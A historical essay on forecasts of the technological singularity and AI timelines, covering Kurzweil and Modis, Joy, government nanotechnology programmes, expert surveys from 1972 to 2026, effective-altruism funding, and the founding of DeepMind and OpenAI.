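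### A chart of milestones

Kurzweil took lists of the most important events since the beginning of the universe and plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes marked in powers of ten. The first complex cells came two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The points fell close to a straight line. He reported the same pattern when he combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

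The bias towards recent events that Sandberg described could produce the same line. Suppose someone lists events from 900, 300, 100 and 33 years ago. The gaps are 600, 200 and 67 years. Each gap is two-thirds of the earlier event's age, so these points also fall on a straight line.

### Theodore Modis objects to the use of his data

All the data for these combined charts came from two articles by Theodore Modis, the physicist who had found an S-curve in the same events. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained how weak some of the lists were. Only Sagan's covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had sent a list without dates, and Modis added them himself. Another list was Modis's own guesses, heavily influenced by the other lists, and one came from a biology professor's homework assignment. Kurzweil had then added a fifteenth list, which was the average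 of thirteen others.

(Boyer's list also continued into the future. His next two milestones were that humans devastate the environment and that humans disappear.)

Modis had combined the lists into 28 milestones and tried to work out how much change each one brought. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all 28 are equally important, the change $\Delta C$ that a milestone brings is

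$$\Delta C = \frac{I}{\Delta t}$$

where $I$ is the shared importance and $\Delta t$ the time until the next one. A milestone followed by another after 50 years therefore brings twice as much change as one followed by another after 100.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) fitted two curves to the results. In the first, the amount of change grows by the same factor from each milestone to the next. The second follows the growth rate of an S-curve, rising and then falling. Both fit the past well but give very different dates for future milestones.

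| Future milestone | S-curve | Constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The constant-factor curve that Modis calls exponential is exponential only as a function of the number of milestones. As a function of time it is hyperbolic, and reaches infinitely many milestones by about 2023. Kurzweil's law describes a different kind of growth from his chart, because a pace that doubles every decade produces only a finite number of milestones by any given date.

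Modis preferred the S-curve, though he admitted that its slightly better fit was a weak argument for it. The curve's midpoint fell in the mid-1990s, which would mean that the pace of change was already starting to slow. He also wondered whether the acceleration might be an illusion of memory. Someone had told him to add Facebook to his list, but he doubted that anyone would know what it was in a thousand years.

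Modis's other main argument was about the "knee", the point at which Kurzweil thought exponential growth turns explosive. Modis showed that an exponential has no such point, because stretching the vertical axis moves the apparent knee. He nevertheless used the knee to estimate ceilings. In cases such as American oil production, he judged that growth had begun to look explosive at roughly a tenth of its final level, so he expected Kurzweil's trends to have about a tenfold increase left. This estimate is hard to accept because, as he had just shown, the position of the knee depends on how the graph is drawn.

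### Kurzweil's reply and Modis's missed forecasts

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) printed Modis's paper with a short comment by Vinge and a longer reply by Kurzweil. Kurzweil complained that he had made the point about S-curves himself. He wrote that his law covers only the price, performance and capacity of information technology, so Modis's examples of car accidents and AIDS cases were irrelevant. He argued that the number of bits sent over the internet could keep growing even after everyone was online and the number of users had levelled off. He added that software was also improving. By 2003 a computer could solve one planning problem about 43 million times faster than in 1988, and faster processors accounted for a factor of only about 1,000.

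This answers the points about car accidents and AIDS cases, but Kurzweil did not defend the milestones. The narrower law hardly covers them, since events such as an asteroid strike and the appearance of the first mammals are not usually considered information technology. Fisher and Severini describe how the law grew from an observation about computer hardware into an account of the purpose of the universe, but Kurzweil responded to Modis's criticism by returning to the claim about hardware.

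They still disagreed about whether a chain of S-curves eventually forms one large S-curve. Modis thought it does, and that the later curves become smaller. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but he accepted that physics limits computing and put the limit trillions of times higher than the computers of the day. So they were arguing about how high the limit was, which is very hard to estimate from early data.

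Modis's own forecasts have done badly. In 2012 he wrote that American internet use had already peaked at 72% of the population, but a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that nine in ten American adults used the internet every day. He expected use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years, but by 2022 well over half of the people there were online. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold. The Intel processor he gave as his latest example had about 3 billion, but a graphics chip that Nvidia released in 2022 had 80 billion.

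He did allow that internet use might start a new S-curve after about a decade. This caveat makes his error more understandable, but it is also very close to Kurzweil's idea that new S-curves keep growth going.

Modis has done better on the milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a twenty-year update, he pointed out that the constant-factor curve had predicted three milestones by 2018 and that none had appeared. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, fourteen years later than the constant-factor curve predicted and ten years earlier than the other curve did. He puts AI at the peak of a new S-curve, fitted to a shorter list of milestones. But the old curve also peaked at its latest milestone, the internet, so his method has not yet shown change slowing down.

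### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, Kurzweil's most prominent early opponent, accepted most of his forecast. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. *Wired* published Joy's reply, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in April 2000.

Joy agreed that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as those of 2000. He was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but he thought a small group with the right knowledge might cause a catastrophe with these technologies. He therefore wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, with inspections to check that they had. He cited the American decision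 in 1969 to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

Kurzweil opposed giving up the research, but he often defended Joy's claim that the machines were possible. When a Nobel laureate on one panel dismissed self-copying nanomachines as a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But he said the rate was doubling every decade, so they would take only 25 years. He and Joy disagreed mainly about politics. Kurzweil thought that only a totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban, and that the research would otherwise continue in secret.

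Joy's essay appeared just after the peak of the dot-com boom, in a magazine that had mostly celebrated new technology. Readers probably found his warning harder to dismiss because he had made a fortune in computing. Kurzweil's forecast was also unusual after the crash, because he treated the collapse in share prices as almost irrelevant. He argued that investors had expected far too much, but that people had adopted the internet at a smooth exponential rate through boom and bust.

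### Federal money for nanotechnology

The American government was increasing its support for nanotechnology, one of the fields that worried Joy. In January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in a speech at the California Institute of Technology. He asked Congress for nearly $500 million for its first year, almost double what the government was already spending on the field. He imagined doctors finding tumours only a few cells across, and the contents of the Library of Congress stored in a device the size of a sugar cube.

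Most of the money went to research on materials, chemistry and electronics at very small scales. Drexler's idea of assemblers helped to make nanotechnology exciting, but the programme's leaders generally distanced themselves from it. Joy had just presented assemblers to a large audience as a threat to all life.

Forecasts of superhuman AI reached Congress in 2003. Kurzweil testified to a House committee that April about the social effects of nanotechnology. In December, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The law required officials to consider ethical concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Members of Congress could vote for that clause without believing that such an AI was likely.

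### *Converging Technologies* and the European answer

A second federal project came closer to Kurzweil's vision. In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on using technology to improve people. Mihail Roco, the main architect of the nanotechnology programme, and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002).

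*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were coming together because scientists could now study and alter matter, living cells and brains at the same tiny scale. It recommended that the government make this convergence a national research priority. It said that fast direct links between brains and machines, and stronger, healthier bodies that were easier to repair, were possible within ten or twenty years. It also suggested that the century might end with "evolution to a higher level of compassion and accomplishment".

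Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker whose allies had written the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", contributed an essay. The workshop took place less than three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and national security was one of its main themes. For example, contributors proposed ways to make soldiers and pilots more capable.

Roco and Bainbridge listed many of the same technologies as Kurzweil, though they did not predict an intelligence explosion or give a date for a singularity. Their report carried the name of the country's main funder of basic science. The report brought human enhancement more prestige than money, because the government never created a converging-technologies programme on the scale of its nanotechnology programme.

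The European Commission set up its own expert group. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wrote its 2004 report, *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies*. The group agreed that the fields were converging but objected to making it the goal to improve individual people. It wanted Europeans to choose a social problem first and then bring together whichever disciplines could help, including the social sciences and humanities. It favoured engineering "for the mind" over engineering "of the mind", or roughly, designing better tools and surroundings for people instead of altering their brains.

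American and European officials were looking at much the same science but wanted it to serve different public purposes, as American and South Korean officials had with nuclear power. The European group disagreed mostly about what public money should be for. It did not show that brain implants were impossible, but its objection did not depend on that.

In 2007 Nordmann criticized the reasoning behind such forecasts more directly. He argued that a writer begins by saying that if some technology becomes possible, it will raise a serious problem, but a few pages later drops the "if" and urges everyone to deal with the problem now. Nordmann thought this wasted attention that existing technologies needed. The habit he describes is real and helps explain how a remote possibility can come to seem urgent. But people can prepare for a problem while still treating it as uncertain, as they do when they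 insure a house against fire.

### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Private sponsors were more willing than governments to use the word "singularity". In May 2006 the Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with one of the university's academic programmes as a partner. The main backer was Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune at the online payments company PayPal and invested early in Facebook. Kurzweil was the chief attraction, and more than a thousand people came. The organizers also invited doubters, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

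The summits helped the institute because Kurzweil's fame brought an audience of investors, scientists and reporters to Yudkowsky, whose ideas about making AI safe were little known outside a few online communities. Both men expected superhuman intelligence within decades, so they did not have to agree on everything else.

Thiel's interest was partly political. In an April 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He hoped new technology would let people escape politics, and he had given money to a project for independent communities at sea, much like the Extropia that Tom Bell had once proposed.

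The 2009 summit took place in New York, a year after the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and both Kurzweil and Thiel presented rapid technological change as a remedy. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Kurzweil began one talk by saying that if everything was "going to hell in a handbasket", then genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the three fields that Joy had wanted to restrain, would save us. Thiel told the same meeting that he worried most about the singularity taking too long to arrive.

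### Singularity University

In February 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, announced Singularity University. It rented space at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where O'Neill's colleagues had designed a space settlement in 1975. The centre's director, Simon Worden, supported the plan, and Google gave more than $250,000. That summer about 40 students, chosen from some 1,200 applicants, took a nine-week course costing $25,000.

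Singularity University did not award degrees. Students heard lectures on fast-moving technologies and planned projects that might help a billion people within ten years. Executives could pay for a much shorter course. Participants did not have to expect a singularity in 2045, and a manager might reasonably attend just to learn about cheap sensors or gene sequencing. The school mostly taught that technology was accelerating, a much more modest claim than its name suggested.

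NASA mainly rented space to Singularity University. As with Vinge's symposium in 1993, the agency's name appeared beside the forecast, though it did not endorse it. The support of Google, which hired Kurzweil in 2012, mattered more because the company had its own money, computers and AI researchers.

### Alexander Panov and Andrey Korotayev

In Russia, a few scholars arrived at similar dates with hardly any help from business. They worked in what is now called Big History, which treats the evolution of the universe, life and society as one story. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* credits the Russians Akop Nazaretyan and Alexander Panov and the economic historian Graeme Snooks with bringing the singularity into this field. The Russian scholars could also draw on work from their own country. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had studied the hyperbolic growth of world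 population, and the historian Igor Diakonov had noticed that historical periods kept getting shorter.

Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, listed about twenty turning points from the origin of life to the information revolution. He found that each phase was, on average, about 2.7 times as long as the next. Phases that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite time. If the latest phase lasted $L$ years, all the later ones together last

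$$\frac{L}{2.7} + \frac{L}{2.7^2} + \frac{L}{2.7^3} + \dots = \frac{L}{1.7} \approx 0.6L$$

years. Panov put the end of the series at about 2004, give or take fifteen years. He did not expect superhuman machines at that date. He took it to mean that a pattern that had lasted about four billion years was ending, and that evolution on Earth would have to continue in some other way.

Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow anthropologist who had also modelled population growth, later tested Panov's list and the milestones in Kurzweil's book. He used the formula

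$$y = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

where $y$ is the number of milestones per year, $C$ a constant, $t$ the date and $t^*$ the date at which the formula becomes infinite. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he reported a very close fit for both lists, with the infinite point around 2027 for Panov's and 2029 for Kurzweil's. These are remarkably close to the 2026 that von Foerster's group had calculated from population.

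The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final entries largely determine the date. If a list's last phase ran from 1950 to 1995, roughly from the transistor to the public internet, then with Panov's factor of 2.7 the series ends about 26 years later, in 2021, regardless of when earlier events occurred. Two scholars who drew up lists around 2000 and regarded the same recent inventions as important would therefore get similar dates.

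Korotayev took the milestones from Kurzweil's book and fitted a hyperbola, a curve that rises even faster than Kurzweil's law and reaches infinity in the late 2020s. He expected growth to leave the hyperbola before then, as world population already had, and the pace of development to slow gradually. His conclusion was nearly the same as Modis's.

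## Expert surveys, tests of predicted dates and philanthropic money, 2007 to 2021

Kurzweil and Korotayev derived their dates for the singularity from curves, but others suspected that forecasters were choosing dates they hoped to live to see. Several researchers tested this suspicion between 2007 and 2016.

### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993, the year of Vinge's essay, the MIT researcher Pattie Maes gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the two matched for every forecaster. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

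Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, revived the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope about other technologies. Under Kelly's law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. The obvious motive is the wish to escape death, but Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to picture any world after their own death, so they tend to place whatever they do picture before it.

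The best-known forecasts fit this pattern. Good was 48 when he published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, which he expected by 2000, the year he would turn 84. Vinge was also 48 when he spoke in Ohio, and his predicted range ended in 2030, the year he would turn 86. Kurzweil was 57 when he wrote that the singularity would come in 2045, the year he turns 97.

But a 48-year-old who names any date in the next forty years will fit about as well. Kelly's own chart was no stricter. It assumed that everyone lives to 100, and it put the singularity within the forecaster's lifetime in about half of the cases.

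### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested the law on a much larger collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

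Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a poll of experts. If a forecaster had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He had to use his judgement for some entries, because a phrase like "during this century" could mean a range or a deadline. He gave a poll of dozens of scientists the same weight as one journalist's guess.

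For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. If people predict that AI will arrive at the very end of their lives, as Maes thought, the predicted year and the year of death should nearly coincide. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22%). That is hardly more than the roughly nine cases expected by chance if the differences were spread evenly over sixty years.

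*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, reached the same conclusion by another method. If the law held, a thirty-year-old forecaster would expect AI in about fifty years and a sixty-year-old in about twenty, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In a later version of the same data, the correlation was -0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts noted that this result may not apply to the people Maes had in mind. Human-level AI would not directly save anyone from dying, but copying a mind into a computer might, so wishful thinking could still affect predictions of when that will be possible.

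Armstrong and Sotala did find that people often predicted AI would arrive in about twenty years. The predicted wait was between 16 and 25 years in 34% of the predictions they classed as expert and 39% of the rest. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too distant for the prediction to be proved wrong during their career.

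They found a similar pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any collection of predictions that had failed by 2012 would consist mostly of short-range ones, whatever the forecasters' habits. A 1970 prediction that AI was eighty years away, for example, could not yet have failed.

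Armstrong (2012) presented the results at that year's Singularity Summit, so this criticism of predicted dates reached many of the people who made them. He and Sotala concluded that anyone giving a date for AI should be far more uncertain about it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) then examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009. Volunteers judged that fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions had come true, while he had scored himself at 86%.

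### The wrong column

The 2012 study's best-known finding, that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached their date, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

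AI Impacts found clear differences between forecasters when it grouped them by the work they did. The medians below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions made since 2000. The percentages come from a breakdown that Armstrong sent to Grace with a warning that the data were very sparse.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Expected it in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in over 75 years |
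|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People working directly towards AGI gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. This could mean that the AGI community teaches its members what to expect. It could equally mean that people who already expect AGI soon choose to work on it, or that those who work on it know something the others don't. A table with one date per person can't separate these explanations. Somebody would have to survey the same people before and after they started working on AGI.

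The collection also leaves out people who made no public prediction. MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, acknowledged that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to say so in public. A rough check in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion, found that surveys of similar groups gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements did.

People who say "twenty years" out of habit can still name the correct year, even though habit is a poor reason for a forecast. Counted from 2012, a horizon of 15 to 25 years gives 2027 to 2037, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, some of the habitual forecasts will have been right too.

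### Who was in the room

Surveys seemed to avoid such problems, because they can include people who would never have published a date. In the earliest notable one, in 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the others called it "substantial".

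Answers to later polls varied widely depending on who attended the meeting. At a 2006 conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, the organizers asked 123 people when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Three years later, the median estimates of 21 people at an AGI conference were 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. William Sims Bainbridge, co-editor of *Converging Technologies*, polled people at three conferences on that subject and got a median of 2085 for the knowledge and computing power to build a machine equivalent to the brain. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain such different answers.

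In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to do better by polling four groups in late 2012 and 2013. They avoided the words "singularity", "artificial intelligence" and "AGI", which they thought would annoy some people and attract others. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. They also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow and whether the result would be good or bad for humanity.

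| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
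| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that others had stayed away for the same reason. They picked 28 people who had not replied and urged them by email to respond, but only three did. Those three did not predict an especially late arrival for AI, but they were too few to represent the hundreds who did not reply.

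### *Superintelligence* and the objection to its surveys

Bostrom ran the poll partly for his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a goal incompatible with their survival, and that its makers would have to solve this problem before they built it. Bostrom needed to show the subject was urgent without relying on Vinge or Kurzweil, so he cited the poll and a few other surveys. He concluded that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly good chance of arriving by the middle of the century.

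Fisher and Severini argue that singularity ideas were so common among AI researchers that a poll of them would repeat the same assumptions with "an air of scientific credibility". They point out that the response rate was low, at 31%, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted.

The figures are right, but not all of those conferences were meetings of the forecast's supporters. Dreyfus was a main speaker at the philosophy meeting, which accounts for 43 of the 115 replies. Based on the table, leaving out all the conference participants moves the median date from 2040 to about 2050, which would still have suited Bostrom's argument.

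The objection is much stronger against the survey's other headline finding, that experts saw a nearly one in three chance of a bad outcome. The choice of respondents made AI seem only slightly closer, but it raised this estimate considerably. The two groups from outside the conferences put the chance at about one in five. They gave existential catastrophe a 6% and an 8% chance, while the AGI group gave it 24%.

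In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the surveyed experts had put too little probability on a late arrival of human-level AI. He would have had little reason to say this if he were trying to pass off a singularity forecast as science. Most of the book is about what a superintelligence would do whenever it came, so it doesn't depend on a date.

Fisher and Severini also claim more broadly that researchers had absorbed their expectations from the singularity movement. This is harder to test, because even a perfect random sample of AI researchers would not show where each of them got their expectations.

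### The medians from 2016 to 2026

Later researchers dealt with the sampling problem by writing to everyone who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and her colleagues got answers from 352 of them in 2016. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists some of their questions, such as when AI would fold laundry, write high school essays or beat people at Angry Birds. Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 and received 2,778 replies. They checked for participation bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

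These surveys asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's "most professions".

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The date barely moved in six years and then came 13 years closer in one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

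The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than ChatGPT did. The organizers of the 2023 survey asked some researchers, picked at random, when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the combined forecast for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the one for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

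This is also some evidence against Fisher and Severini's suspicion. If researchers had firmly adopted a date from the singularity movement, a change of wording should not have shifted it by two generations. It seems more likely that many of them had no settled opinion and worked one out when asked. They also disagreed widely. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that a quarter of experts gave automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. It advises against quoting a single year.

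The newest figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Under the institute's strict definition, AGI must outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

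The panel gave an 80% chance that AGI comes at all and, if it does, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. Based on the panel's other figures, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. So the newest median isn't earlier than the one from 2023, although the definitions differ too much for a strict comparison. The panel changed its mind more about how important AI would be. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

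People who choose to follow AI closely give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for human-level AI in a survey open to anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the same split among superforecasters. In 2022, a general group of superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a team that had studied AI in much more depth, gave it about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030.

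Enthusiasts have done better on short-term questions, though critics usually treat such enthusiasm as bias. The open survey was about right on AI systems' 2025 scores on standard tests. The median expert on the larger panel expected the best score on one set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

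The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

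This evidence weakens the idea that a sample full of believers must produce dates that are too early. So far, the broader and more careful samples have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. But this doesn't prove that AGI will come in 2030, since a person can be right about test scores and wrong about when machines will do everyone's job.

### From "singularity" to "existential risk"

As the surveys multiplied, the organizations most worried about a singularity were dropping the word. Late in 2012 the Singularity Institute handed over its annual summit and web address to Singularity University, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The old name had led people to confuse it with the university and to expect Kurzweil's optimism.

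Bostrom also gave up the word "singularity". He wrote in *Superintelligence* that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations", and he used "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead. The mockery continued despite the new terms. Eden notes that an American think tank called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" after they expressed concern about AI.

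The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, gave researchers a place to study the subject within a university. James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and lecturing about computers, provided its first funding. Bostrom's term "existential risk" also helped. It covers pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids too, so a donor or a dean could support work on it without believing in a singularity.

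Many of the donors came from effective altruism, a movement that began around 2009, largely among Oxford philosophers, and urges people to give money where it does the most good. Its early members mostly recommended charities that fight malaria and other diseases of poverty. Toby Ord, one of the founders, also worked at Bostrom's institute, which later shared an office building with the movement's main organization.

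In 2013 Bostrom made an argument in the movement's own terms. Suppose that at least $10^{16}$ people could live on Earth in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, then saves on average

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8$$

lives, which is a hundred million. On this reckoning the date of superintelligence hardly matters, because even a tiny chance of preventing a disaster outweighs almost anything else a donor could do. The arithmetic is simple but the inputs are not. It counts the loss of people who would never have existed as equivalent to deaths, and nobody can tell whether a grant cuts the risk by $10^{-8}$, by a thousandth of that or not at all. It might even raise it.

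### Open Philanthropy's grants

The largest funder was skeptical at first. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which rates charities by evidence, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He found its arguments about danger unconvincing and its record unimpressive, and said he would not recommend giving to it.

By then Karnofsky was working with Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who planned to give away most of their fortune. Their joint project became Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about AI, partly after getting to know the people who worried about it. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the industrial revolution, would be developed within twenty years. His argument was far more ordinary than Bostrom's, because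 a 10% chance of an upheaval on that scale would justify some preparation even to someone who cared only about people now alive.

These were among Open Philanthropy's main AI grants of the period.

| Year | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Research grants run by the Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2016 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $0.5 million |
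| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $3.75 million |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | up to £13.4 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million |
| 2020 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $7.7 million |

The institute Yudkowsky founded received much less than the universities or OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's advisers had read its papers in 2016 and thought they showed limited progress. In May 2021, however, an anonymous donor gave it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, twice its largest grant from Open Philanthropy.

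The money paid for new forecasts, though not for a single official one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain and the evolution of life as guides. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, and her median was around 2050. Bostrom's book had used surveys in place of the trend line, but Cotra returned to it. Her method was a far more elaborate version of Moravec's 1988 estimate based on the retina, and Yudkowsky objected to it for that reason, saying that forecasts of this type had always failed.

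### DeepMind

These circles also helped start two of the companies that later tried to build AGI. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2000 and was impressed by its figures on computing power. His doctoral thesis on "machine super intelligence" won a $10,000 prize from a Canadian offshoot of the Singularity Institute. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

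In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors were interested in general intelligence. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that summer's Singularity Summit, where they hoped to meet its main backer, Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced them to him. Thiel's fund invested about £1.4 million, most of the company's first round. Musk invested later, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky and wanted some influence over the company's approach to safety.

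Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale. DeepMind's spending then grew so much that it lost £477 million in 2019 alone, several times the total of all the grants in the table.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began largely as a response to that purchase. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded. A month later Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

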